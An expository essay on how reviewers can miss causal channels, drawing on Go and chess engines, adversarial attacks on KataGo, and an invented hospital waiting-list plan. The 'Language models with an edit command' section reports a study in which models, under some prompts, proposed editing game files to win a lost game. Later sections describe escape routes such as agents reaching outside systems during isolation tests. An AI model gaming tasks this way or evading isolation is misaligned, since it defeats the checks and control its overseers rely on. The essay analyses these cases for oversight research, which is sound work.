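# Closed game rules and open-world plans: can a reviewer be warned of a mechanism missing from their model?

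## What the rules of a board game tell a reviewer

A *reviewer* is the person or group that must approve or reject a plan before anyone carries it out, such as a hospital board voting on a reorganisation, an engineer signing off a design, or a chess trainer deciding whether a pupil should take up an opening that a computer recommends. The *reviewer's model* is the picture of how things work that she uses to judge the plan, made up of the variables, actions and causal links she takes into account. The model always leaves something out, but this usually does no harm.

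A *channel* is a causal path by which an action affects an outcome. If a plan works through a channel missing from a reviewer's model, she may approve a harmful plan or reject a good one without knowing there was a question to ask. Whether anyone can warn her is a hard problem. Board games are a useful place to start because their rules completely remove one part of the difficulty.

A Go teacher is reviewing the moves of a program that plays better than any human. It puts a stone where no teacher would, and she cannot say what the stone is for. A hospital manager is reviewing a computer-made plan to shorten waiting times in the emergency department, and he cannot see why one step moves the delivery of clean linen from the morning to the late afternoon. He also has a *plan summary*, a shorter account of the plan written so that a reviewer can judge it. According to the summary, the new delivery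 time lets staff prepare beds sooner. That may be true, but the change may also free a lift at the hour when patients go up to the wards, or it may work through something that neither the manager nor the writer of the summary has thought of.

Both reviewers are puzzled, but the Go teacher already knows every kind of thing that her stone can do.

### A closed rule set, worked on tic-tac-toe

A *closed rule set* is a complete list of possible states, legal actions, the result of each action and the conditions for winning, where nothing outside the list affects the game's result. In symbols, it consists of a set of states S with a starting state; a set A(s) of legal actions for each state s; a transition function T(s, a), which gives the state that follows when a player takes action a in state s; and a function W(s), which gives the game's result if s ends the game. The sequence of legal actions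 therefore fixes the result, whatever the weather or the players' mood.

For a two-player game without chance or hidden information, these parts also fix the value of every state under best play. Let W be +1 for a first-player win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a second-player win. Then:

- V(s) = W(s), if the game is over in s;
- V(s) = the largest V(T(s, a)) over all legal a, if the first player is to move;
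- V(s) = the smallest V(T(s, a)) over all legal a, if the second player is to move.

Computer scientists call this calculation minimax. Nothing appears in it that is absent from the rules.

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to carry the calculation through. Each of nine cells is empty or holds an X or an O, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 patterns, though play can never reach most of them. Lomont (2024), in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, wrote a program that plays out every possible game and published the code. It counts 5,478 distinct positions and 255,168 games, of which the first player wins 131,184, the second player wins 77,904, and 46,080 end in a draw. Ordinary counting confirms both totals:

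| Marks on the board | Reachable positions | Games that end here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 72 | 0 |
| 3 | 252 | 0 |
| 4 | 756 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,260 | 1,440 |
| 6 | 1,520 | 5,328 |
| 7 | 1,140 | 47,952 |
| 8 | 390 | 72,576 |
| 9 | 78 | 127,872 |
| Total | 5,478 | 255,168 |

In the row for five marks, three Xs can occupy the nine cells in 84 ways and two Os can occupy the remaining six in 15, which gives 84 × 15 = 1,260 positions. For a game to end at that point, X must have filled one of eight lines. X can do so in any of 6 orders, and O can place two marks among the other six cells in any of 30 ways, which gives 8 × 6 × 30 = 1,440 games. Later rows also need a correction for positions that can't be reached because an earlier win would have ended the game.

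Every possible game of tic-tac-toe can be listed, so a reviewer can settle any claim about a move. Suppose X opens in the top left corner, a program playing O takes the centre, and the reviewer asks why it didn't take the top middle cell instead. If O goes there, X can win by first taking the middle left cell, which threatens the left column. O has to block at the bottom left. X then takes the centre and threatens both the middle row and a diagonal, and O can block only one of them. No undiscovered fact about the top middle cell could change this result. Lomont reduced perfect play, moving first or second, to a table of 96 positions, which a patient person could check by hand.

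### What survives in chess and Go

Nobody can do this for chess, where estimates of the number of positions run to about 10⁴⁴, or for Go, where Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives 10¹⁷⁰ possible board configurations. The formula for V still defines the value of every position, but engines can search only a small part of the tree and must estimate the rest.

The list of mechanisms is still complete. In Go a player places a stone on an empty point or passes. Stones left without an adjacent empty point come off the board, a further rule prevents repetition, and at the end the players count what each of them holds. Even a deep move acts by changing which positions can follow. So if a commentator explains that a stone "builds influence towards the centre" and misses the real reason, he has missed some sequence of legal moves in which the stone matters. The Go teacher can look for that sequence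 by playing the reply that seems to refute the move and having the engine respond. At every step she can check that the response is legal and see what it does to the board. The sequence is among those the rules allow her to try, though her search may fail to find it and a strong engine's evaluation is not a proof.

This applies only to the game that the rules define. The rule book does not cover software faults that a player can exploit, or the chance that a human opponent might lose his nerve.

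Knowing the rules of chess helps a reviewer more than knowing the laws of physics would help the manager with his linen, although those laws also govern everything that happens in a hospital. The rules of chess apply to the pieces and squares that the reviewer sees and talks about, and she has the entire state in front of her, so she can apply the rules herself, one move at a time. The laws of physics aren't stated in terms of beds and rotas, and no one has a full description of a hospital. Knowing the rules of chess is still not enough to understand good play, which is why a beginner who has just learnt them understands almost nothing of a grandmaster's game, and why engines still surprise experts.

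### Two kinds of ignorance, and Move 37

The Go teacher suffers from ignorance of consequences. She knows the rules and the position, and lacks only what follows from them. More computation would cure her. The hospital manager may suffer from ignorance of the rules: the list of variables and links from which he reasons may itself be missing an entry, and then further reasoning from that list need not turn the entry up, however long he continues. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a hypothetical system for managing road traffic whose designers take it for granted that the routing infrastructure has no bugs or security holes. They add that such assumptions are mostly never stated, being details that "simply never occurred to the designer". A designer of this kind could calculate traffic flows for a year without meeting the problem. (The same person can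 of course have both kinds of ignorance about the same plan.)

The best-known strange move by a machine belongs with the example of the Go teacher. In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, and won 4–1. On the 37th move of the second game it placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Players call this contact a shoulder hit, and professionals did not play it there. Google's account of the match puts the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, and an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture traces that number to AlphaGo's own calculations. The number is therefore a program's estimate of how unusual the move was, not of how good it was. Google gives the same odds for the 78th move of the fourth game, which Lee found while working from the same rules and with which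 he beat AlphaGo.

Explanations of Move 37 appeared almost at once, and they described its consequences on the board. On the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that the move, a shoulder hit, made two earlier and equally odd-looking moves work, the 15th and the 29th, and that AlphaGo ended up with about 10 points of territory in that area. That September, the American Go E-Journal (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, announced analyses of all five games by three professionals, who could draw on AlphaGo's running assessments. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a different engine, KataGo, reviewed the game and would have played exactly the same move after one other exchange.

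None of this proves that Move 37 was best, since Go on a full-sized board remains unsolved and two engines can share a mistake. But the commentators could test the move without learning any new fact about how Go works. Professionals also adopted the style. DeepMind (2017) quotes Zhou Ruiyang, one of the three commentators, saying that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore". The rules had always allowed these moves, but players had ruled them out by habit, which examples can change.

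### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence on whether people can learn new concepts from an engine comes from chess. Anecdotes about professionals who changed their style do not show that they can. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human concepts correspond to patterns inside its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack.

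The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal space of numbers. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines that it had examined and dropped, then solved for the simplest direction that separated the two. This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an early training snapshot of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished program, trained it on positions that exemplified the concept, and checked whether it did better on new ones. The second tested whether the concept was novel, meaning that patterns drawn from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns drawn from human games.

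Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then worked through the surviving concepts in three phases. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuation, and finally solved new puzzles built on the same concepts. Each player had a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

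| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after, a rise from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since thirteen whole-number changes with this mix of rises and falls give a standard error of at least about 0.3, but the gain is still more than twice that.

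The study tested only four grandmasters, and the researchers themselves call the result a proof of concept. They also concede that the second phase may simply have primed the players to look for odd, complicated moves, regardless of the concept being taught. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to distinguish this priming from learning the concept. The researchers ran that comparison for the AI student, which gained much less from randomly chosen positions, but report none for the grandmasters. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, because its choice served as the answer key. In chess, that is probably close to playing strength, but not the same.

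Even with those reservations, the teaching method matters for the two reviewers. The grandmasters learned from moves alone, with no names or explanations for the concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put his bishop on e3, a natural developing square. AlphaZero put it on g5, let a black pawn attack it from h6, and only then retreated to e3. This apparent waste of time matters a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, nine points of material for six on the usual scale. White stands better because the pawn on h6 has weakened the black king's shelter. With the pawn still on h7, White would be lost. A summary that read "improves the bishop" would have omitted this weakness, on which the plan depends, but a grandmaster who played through the line would have encountered it without being told.

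That recovery depended on a complete set of rules that teacher and pupil shared. Because the grandmasters knew the effect of every move, a sequence of moves could convey the idea, and they could try alternatives in their heads. Schut and colleagues note that in other domains, communicating knowledge found only in the machine may require new language. They avoid that need by relying on the players' ability to learn patterns from examples of optimal play. They chose chess partly because its results are easier to validate than those of science or medicine. The rules alone were not sufficient. The researchers picked players of this strength because they suspected that only experts at the frontier could grasp the new ideas, and human and machine already shared many concepts from the game.

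In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) presents Move 37 from the match in Seoul as a signal that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. That claim is about what the techniques can find, and it leaves open how well anyone can check their findings. If the hospital manager were shown a simulated afternoon event by event, as the grandmasters were shown AlphaZero's continuations, he could follow every event and still not know whether the simulation included all the ways a linen delivery affects a ward.

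## Where closed rules fail: games as played and systems built to be closed

The hospital manager's doubt about his simulation can also arise about a board game once somebody plays it. The functions T and W describe a game, but a match also needs players who choose the moves, an arbiter or program that applies the rules, and a table or computer that holds the position. The description includes none of these, and each can change who wins. Closure is therefore a property of the description, and a reviewer can rely on it only as far as the match follows that description. A match can differ from the description because of the wording of a rule, the version of the rules chosen, the software that applies them, or something that happens in the room where people play.

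### The wording of the castling law

Rulebooks are written in prose, which can leave gaps that a mathematical function cannot. The best-known supposed gap in chess concerns castling, a single move in which the king goes two squares towards a rook and the rook lands next to it on the far side. Castling is allowed only if neither piece has moved before. In 1972 the Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé published a joke problem about this in the magazine *Schaakbulletin*, and Futility Closet's *Outside the Box* (2009) reproduces it. White must give checkmate in two moves. White first advances a pawn to e8, at the far end of the board, and exchanges it for a rook. Black's king moves to g2. White then castles vertically, moving the king up the board from e1 to e3 and the new rook down from e8 to e2, which gives checkmate. Neither the king nor the new rook had moved before. The law of the time, as Futility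 Closet quotes it, required the king to go "two squares toward the rook", and that wording did not rule out going up the board.

The story usually ends with a change to the rules. According to Futility Closet, the problem set off a long debate in Dutch and Belgian chess columns, after which FIDE, the international chess federation, specified a rook "on the same rank" (horizontal row). The chess news site ChessBase gives a similar account, qualified with "we believe", but says the added phrase was "along the player's first rank".

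Older texts of the law make this doubtful. In *Castling in Chess*, the chess historian Edward Winter quotes a 1980 handbook in which the law already includes the words "on the same rank". The handbook appeared eight years after the problem, so FIDE could have added them because of Krabbé. But contributors to *FIDE changed the rules!*, an anonymous Chess.com forum thread, trace the requirement to FIDE's 1930 laws, whose French text has the king move to the nearest square of its own colour on the same rank. One contributor says the jokers misquoted the law on purpose and later admitted it. The wording Futility Closet gives does match the law in the 1980 handbook almost exactly, but without the phrase about the rank. The jokers may have misquoted the law, or an edition between 1930 and 1972 may have dropped the phrase. Only the text in force in 1972 could settle this. Vertical castling was probably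 never legal, but the joke may well have led FIDE to tidy its wording decades later, since the phrase about the first rank appears in FIDE's *Laws of Chess* (2009).

Even a real gap of this kind would have done little harm, because no tournament player thought that kings could castle up the board. A programmer who writes the function T also has to decide whether a king on e1 and a rook on e8 may castle, so working code cannot contain the ambiguity. The joke is more useful as a reminder that players fill gaps in a rulebook from shared habit, usually without noticing.

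FIDE openly relies on arbiters to handle situations that its laws of chess don't cover. The preface to the 2009 laws says they "cannot cover all possible situations that may arise during a game", and FIDE (2023) kept the sentence. Arbiters are to reason from similar cases, and the 2009 preface warns that too detailed a rule might stop an arbiter from finding a fair solution. The 2009 laws start with basic rules of play, which come close to a closed rule set, but the competition rules that follow deal with things that S and T don't include. For example, players must not punch the clock or knock it over. A player whose train is late can lose the game, because anyone who arrives after the start of the session loses unless the competition has set a different limit.

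### KataGo and the choice of scoring rules

Two people can each have a complete set of rules and still disagree about who won. The clearest case involves KataGo, the Go engine AI Sensei used to review Move 37. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to predict the replies, but it could not see the network's internal numbers. During a game it could make only the moves open to any other player.

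The attacking program found a way to win by passing. It secured one corner of the board and scattered a few stones that could not survive through the much larger area that KataGo surrounded. KataGo passed, as a human player might in an obviously won position. The attacker passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points.

The reason is how those stray stones are scored. Human players normally agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo's researchers had trained and configured it for the Tromp-Taylor rules, which were written for computers and omit this step. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders that player's stones alone. Suppose the attacker's corner covers 60 of the board's 361 points, the attacker has 10 stray stones elsewhere, and KataGo has 50 stones around them. Human players would remove the 10 stones and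 give KataGo everything outside the corner, so KataGo would win by 301 to 60. Under Tromp-Taylor, the 241 empty points that border both colours count for neither player. The attacker wins by 70 to 50, a margin larger than the few points White customarily receives for moving second.

This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means KataGo chose each move directly from its neural network's output. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the attacker lost to human amateurs. A very small amount of search by KataGo, eight positions per move, reduced the attacker's win rate to 88% if the attacker simulated that search in full and to 15% if it used an approximation that took less computation.

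Both ways of counting are closed rule sets. They share nearly all of T and differ in W, the function that gives the result. A Go teacher expecting the human convention would understand every move in such a game but be baffled by the result, and one question about the scoring would clear it up. This is a mild form of ignorance of the rules, because the missing rule is published and someone present knows it.

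Wang and colleagues then blocked this route by hand, barring KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The restricted version was about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both searched 2,048 positions per move. A new attacker, trained against this version, won without exploiting the scoring rules. In what the researchers call the cyclic attack, it led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and leave it open to capture. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help, and it also worked on other strong Go programs.

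KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained networks beat the old attacker and still lost to new ones:

| Attack | KataGo network | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 2022 | none | 99.9% |
| Cyclic | 2022, barred from early passing | none | 100% |
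| Cyclic | 2022, barred from early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic | 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Gift of two stones | December 2023, retrained | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic | December 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic, with a larger ring | May 2024, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |

The researchers put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 positions per move, so in all but the first two rows the engine is stronger than any person. They also had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds, and they built a Go engine on a different type of network. New attackers beat both the resulting defender and the new engine.

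The gift attack in the table depends on superko, the rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to take one back, but superko forbids the recapture because it would repeat a position. The blunder is odd because KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves that superko forbids.

The cyclic and gift attacks, unlike the passing trick, work even when both sides know the correct rules. Every capture is legal, and an amateur can easily learn to defend a ring of stones. The weakness is in KataGo, and a description of Go contains no facts about KataGo. The Go teacher could find the blunder by checking the moves against the rules, but she would probably make the same mistake if she relied on KataGo's judgement of the position.

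### A move that made opponents run out of memory

A plan can also win a game through the machinery that runs it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a graduate class in artificial intelligence that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. For their final project, students wrote programs that competed at five-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe, on an infinitely large board. Most of the programs searched ahead through possible moves. One entry was a neural network produced by artificial evolution, a process that makes random changes to many candidates and keeps those that score best. The way the network's output encoded positions allowed it to choose squares an enormous distance from the other pieces.

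Networks that opened with such a move won many of their games because the opposing programs crashed and forfeited. Those programs stored the board as a grid and enlarged it to include each new piece. A piece 10,000 squares across and 10,000 squares up needs a grid of 100 million cells. At one byte per cell, that is 100 megabytes, more memory than most desktop computers had at the time.

A reviewer judging this move by the rules would have correctly predicted its effect on the board. She would have advised against it as a wasted turn, because one piece far from all the others contributes nothing to a line of five. But the move decided the match because its coordinates affected how the opponent used memory. To predict that, she would have needed to know how the other students had stored their boards and to see why that mattered, which more knowledge of five-in-a-row would not have taught her.

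Nobody involved in producing the move needed to know this either. The evolutionary process favoured networks that won, and a network that named distant squares won whether or not anything in it represented computer memory. There was no plan that a student could have read to learn why the program made the move. The move seems legal on an infinite board, but Lehman and colleagues call such moves "non-existent", so one could argue that the organisers should have disallowed them. A limit on the coordinates would have prevented programs from winning this way.

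The story is based on a first-hand recollection. Lehman and colleagues collected such anecdotes from people working in the field, chose the best of 90 submissions and describe the result as fact-checked, but they give no match records for this one. It shows that a legal move can win because of how the software is implemented. Estimating how often that happens would require the wider record of specification gaming.

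### Language models with an edit command

In the 1997 class, the way around the rules was an accident that nobody had pointed out. *Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) gave language models an obvious one in ordinary tic-tac-toe and measured how often they took it. A prompt described a game in progress and the computer files that supposedly ran it, and the model replied once with what it would do next. Neither the game nor the files existed, so nothing was executed.

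The model played X in a lost position. With the cells numbered 1 to 9 from left to right and top to bottom, O held 1, 3 and 5, X held 2, 4 and 6, and it was X's turn. O threatened to complete one diagonal at 7 and the other at 9. X could not win on that move, because O held a cell in every line through X's pieces. X could block only one of the two threats, and O would then win with the other. Malmqvist calls this a near-certain loss against a perfect opponent, but under the minimax formula the loss is certain.

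The actions listed in the prompt included making a legal move, leaving the session and editing any file, such as the current board, the game's program or the program that played O. A model could therefore propose to put another X on the board, to declare a full board a win for X, or to replace the opponent with code that handed the turn straight back. Malmqvist counted all of these as edits.

He tested three models: o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, and r1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each received six different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a task. The entries show how often each model proposed an edit, in per cent:

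| System prompt | o1 | r1 | o3-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aim to win | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Never consider a losing move | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Do anything to succeed | 28 | 36 | 62 | 42 |
| You are an "evil" player | 11 | 48 | 75 | 44.7 |
| Always find a "creative" way to win | 63 | 81 | 80 | 74.7 |
| Average over all prompts | 17.5 | 27.5 | 37.1 | 27.4 |

Malmqvist gives 77.3% for the "creative" prompt, but his figures for the three models average 74.7%. The discrepancy makes no substantive difference. With no system prompt, all three models always made a legal move and accepted the loss. When told never to consider a losing move, they chose to leave the session in more than half of cases. Leaving did not count as an edit, although Malmqvist regards it as another way of gaming the task.

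Malmqvist concludes that models that reason better are more likely to exploit weaknesses. Three models in one scenario are weak evidence for a trend, and the wording of the prompt made a larger difference than the choice of model. An instruction to find a creative way to win "even when it looks hopeless" could reasonably be read as permission to look beyond the board. He acknowledges that describing the files and the edit command may have primed the models to use them, that the models might act differently in a working environment, and that he has no human results for comparison.

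For a reviewer, the most important feature of the test is that the prompt listed editing the file that stores the board as one of six permitted actions. Editing the file is outside the rules of tic-tac-toe, but the prompt allowed it and its effect was obvious. The models did not have to discover a mechanism, so the test gives no evidence that they could have found one that Malmqvist had missed. It does show that the boundary of the game can matter very little to a player instructed only to win. Anyone who vetted such a system by studying tic-tac-toe would have studied the wrong closed set, because the relevant one was the six permitted actions.

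### Chess in a room

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, considers a game of chess between people in a room and lists ways to win that have little to do with good chess. A player could choose a move especially likely to fool this opponent, or could annoy him, cause a memory lapse, bribe him with candy or a promise to lose future games, drug him, or shoot him. The player could move pieces while the opponent looks away, bribe the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. In the most remote example, the player uses badly designed circuits as a radio to reach a nearby wireless network and builds a more intelligent agent there, which then makes the world look as if the player had won. Yudkowsky also allows for some entirely different path that he has not listed.

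The first several items need no illegal move. Under the laws of chess, a player wins if the opponent resigns, and resigning is always allowed. A bribed player who resigns, or who leaves his queen where it can be taken, does something the rules permit. T has no variable for the player's reasons. The attacks on KataGo also act on how the opponent chooses. So even a perfect implementation of a closed rule set does not limit what can influence the players.

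Displacing pieces or bribing a referee, however, breaks the connection between the rules and the recorded result. FIDE's laws require players to restore displaced pieces, but they can do so only if somebody notices.

Yudkowsky offers the list to support a much broader claim, that almost all real problems are, or for all we know might be, *rich domains*. This is his term for domains that are too large to search fully and whose known mechanics do not let us easily rule outcomes out. The list is an argument by example and contains no measurements. Most of its entries are familiar to anyone who has run a tournament, so it does not prove that a given match contains a channel its organisers have never considered. It does illustrate how such lists are made. Nobody can derive the ways of influencing an opponent from the laws of chess, as they can a knight's moves, so people collect them from experience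 and imagination and have no test for whether the collection is complete.

Yudkowsky also limits his claim with an example. A pebble thrown on Earth changes the gravitational pull on the Moon, but this seems useless because nobody could pick out an effect of the pebble and control it. A plan can use a causal connection only if the planner, or the process that selected the plan, can steer something through it. Many connections fail this condition, and a reviewer can usually ignore them as long as she is right about what can be steered.

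### Closing a system by design

An engineer may object that this is too pessimistic, and that chess in a room is open because nobody has tried very hard to close it. An AI system could allow a short list of actions and block every other request, and for the most critical software, a mathematical proof could show that it does what its specification requires. The reviewer of such a system would seem to be in the same position as the Go teacher.

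Limiting a system to a short list of actions does help. Programs usually act on other systems through an interface that accepts only named operations with specified inputs. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI systems that take actions, call this the most legible kind of access an AI can have. The receiving service can check who is calling, reject badly formed inputs and record every request. By their account, a system that controls laboratory equipment through approved procedures, backed by physical safety locks, may deserve more trust than a seemingly less consequential one with free access to networks and passwords.

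A list of permitted actions, however, closes only A, the set of actions. The rules of Go also supply T, which gives the result of each action. Suppose the hospital's AI is permitted only to set the hour at which clean linen arrives. The manager can read all 24 options in a few seconds, but he can't list what each one does to the patients, because nobody wrote those effects into the interface. Allowing the AI to send a short message to the ward would make the effects much harder to list, because they would depend on everything the nurses might do after reading it.

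Zhu and Cai make the same separation when they discuss testing. Calling the right tool with the right inputs does not establish that anyone authorised the action or that it had the desired result. They also point out that the openness of an environment has little to do with how rich it looks. An elaborate simulation can run inside a program that its operators can reset, while one brief call to an outside service may affect a working bank or hospital. They want a check on the final state of the world that does not rely on the AI's account of what it did. Such a check can find the effects that somebody thought to measure, but it could miss others.

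A proof of correctness goes further, because it does cover T, at least within a computer. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof about roughly ten thousand lines of code. They had written a specification of what the kernel should do in response to every request. The theorem can be stated as follows:

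If the assumptions hold, then behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

The proof shows that the kernel never does anything the specification does not allow, under assumptions that the developers published with it. Among other things, the processor had to behave as modelled, and some low-level code outside the proof had to be correct. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, was correct, though later work removed this assumption for some processors. A further proof showed that the kernel could prevent one program from learning another's secrets, but it explicitly excluded leaks through timing, meaning how long an operation takes.

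In January 2018 researchers disclosed two families of flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in the processors of most computers then in use. To save time, these processors start work that may not be needed, and throw away the result if it isn't. The discarded work still affects the speed of later operations, and by measuring that speed a program could work out data it was not allowed to read. Processors had worked ahead in this way since the 1990s, well before the seL4 proof.

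The disclosures did not refute any step of the proof. Its model included the contents of memory but not the time taken to fetch them, so the theorem never covered leaks through timing. The developers' stated assumptions excluded this kind of leak, which security researchers had studied for years, although few people had expected this particular route. A reviewer could therefore have read in advance that timing was unprotected, even though nobody could have told her what the trouble would be. That is a considerable advantage over ordinary software. But an assumption is listed only if someone has recognised that the proof depends on it, and "the processor behaves as modelled" covers many possibilities that nobody has examined one by one.

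Isolation closes a system more crudely, by cutting the connections between a computer and everything outside it. Anthropic (in July 2026) and OpenAI (in August 2026) both disclosed that AI agents had reached outside systems during tests in which they were supposed to be isolated. A statement that a system is isolated describes its intended connections, so somebody has to check it against the actual ones.

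Closure is still useful. As long as its assumptions hold, the seL4 proof rules out whole classes of programming error in the kernel, including the buffer overflows that have let attackers into many other systems. Attackers have to look elsewhere, and a reviewer can concentrate on the assumptions. Wang and colleagues' restriction on passing is a smaller example. They measured little or no loss of strength in KataGo and confirmed that the new attacker won no games by the old trick. The retraining that Tseng and colleagues tested was less thorough. It stopped the attackers that KataGo had trained against, but variants of the same attack still got through.

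A prohibition blocks every variant of what it forbids, including those its author never imagined, so engineers are right to prefer it where they can state it exactly. At the hospital, an interface that accepts only a delivery hour keeps the AI from changing a drug order, however strange its plan. The manager can approve that much from the interface alone. But whether the late-afternoon delivery is good for the patients depends on how the hospital works, which the interface doesn't describe.

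## What it means for a channel to be missing from a reviewer's model

Drawing the hospital manager's model as a causal graph helps us state exactly what it lacks. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first directly changes the second. A channel is a path of arrows from something the plan does to an outcome.

Let R be the reviewer's graph and G the true one, which contains every variable and arrow that makes a difference to the outcome. For each variable in R, the reviewer also assumes a range of values over which her picture holds. A path in G from an action to an outcome is an *unmodelled channel* if at least one of these is true:

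- a variable on the path does not appear in R;
- an arrow on the path does not appear in R, although the variables at both ends do;
- the plan pushes a variable on the path to a value outside the range the reviewer assumed.

Nobody has G, so the definition gives no procedure for finding missing channels. An arrow that is in the model but has the wrong strength does not count as missing. For example, a manager who expects a new doctor to see ten patients a week, when she sees eight, has made a mistake about something already in his model.

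The definition also needs a convention about the level of detail, because anyone can divide an arrow into smaller steps. A contract, a computer password and a free room all come between hiring a doctor and treating more patients. An arrow in R covers these steps as long as it gives the right result for whatever the plan does. If the plan hires doctors and abolishes their rooms, the arrow no longer covers them.

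### An invented plan for a hospital clinic

In this invented example, a hospital clinic has 4,000 patients on its waiting list. It sees 80 a week, and family doctors refer 80 new ones, so the list stays the same length and a new patient waits 4,000 / 80 = 50 weeks. A computer program proposes a plan with two steps. The clinic would hire staff to raise appointments to 85 a week, and it would replace doctors' one-page referral letter with an online form that takes 40 minutes to fill in.

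The manager's graph is staff → capacity → waiting time. He thinks of the form as a matter for the clerks. If c is the number of appointments a week and r the number of referrals, the wait for a new patient after a year is

wait = (4,000 − 52 × (c − r)) / c weeks.

With c = 85 and r = 80, this gives 44 weeks, a fall of 12%. The program, which uses records from many other clinics, forecasts a fall of 40%. The two figures differ because busy doctors put off filling in the form, and referrals drop to 57 a week.

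| Appointments a week | Referrals a week | List after a year | Wait in weeks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 4,000 | 50.0 | none |
| 85 | 80 | 3,740 | 44.0 | 12% |
| 80 | 57 | 2,804 | 35.1 | 30% |
| 85 | 57 | 2,544 | 29.9 | 40% |

The missing channel is form → referrals → waiting time. The manager's model lacks referrals as a variable because he treats the 80 a week as a constant. Another manager might follow referrals closely but believe that they depend only on how many people fall ill, so her model includes the variable but lacks the arrow from the form. A third might have seen clinics introduce five-minute forms without any effect on referrals. His experience is sound, but it doesn't cover 40-minute forms.

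### Load-bearing channels, means and side effects

A *load-bearing channel* is one without which the plan would not have the effect in question. A reviewer can test for this on paper by holding the channel fixed and recalculating. Suppose the hospital has promised a fall of 25%. With referrals held at 80, the plan achieves a fall of 12% and misses the target, so the referral channel is load-bearing. The plan still achieves a fall of 30% with appointments held at 80, so the staffing channel is not load-bearing.

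Whether a channel is load-bearing depends on which effect the reviewer asks about. If the hospital had promised only 10%, either channel alone would be enough, so neither would count as load-bearing by this test. The reviewer would have to hold both fixed at once to see that the plan needs at least one of them.

Most of what a model leaves out is harmless. The manager's graph omits the colour of the form, the make of the clinic's printers and the route the new staff take to work, though each of these affects something. Every plan has unlimited detail like this, so a warning that the model is incomplete is always true but never useful. The reviewer needs to hear about the missing channels that the plan's success, or some harm, depends on.

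The plan's success and its harm need separate treatment, even though both depend here on the same missing variable, the number of referrals. The fall in referrals is the means by which the plan shortens the wait. Its side effect is that 23 fewer patients arrive each week, or 1,196 a year. Some of them never needed a specialist, but others did, and a forecast of waiting times does not include their untreated illness.

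Suppose the clinic drops the form and recruits its new staff from the hospital's own emergency department. The manager's forecast of 12% is now exactly right, but emergency patients wait longer. The planner's and reviewer's forecasts can therefore agree perfectly despite an unmodelled side effect, although an unmodelled means can show up as a gap between them.

An unmodelled channel can also be beneficial. If referrals had fallen because the form put family doctors in touch with a specialist who answered their questions the same day, the manager would have had good reason to approve the plan, but he might have rejected it because its forecast looked absurd.

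### Why a spread of probabilities does not help

The manager knows his forecast is uncertain. He might think the new staff will bring the clinic to between 82 and 88 appointments a week, which gives a fall of 5% to 19%, and spread his probabilities over that range. But every possibility he considers has 80 referrals, so however he spreads his probabilities, he gives none to a fall in referrals. He does this without having judged how likely such a fall is.

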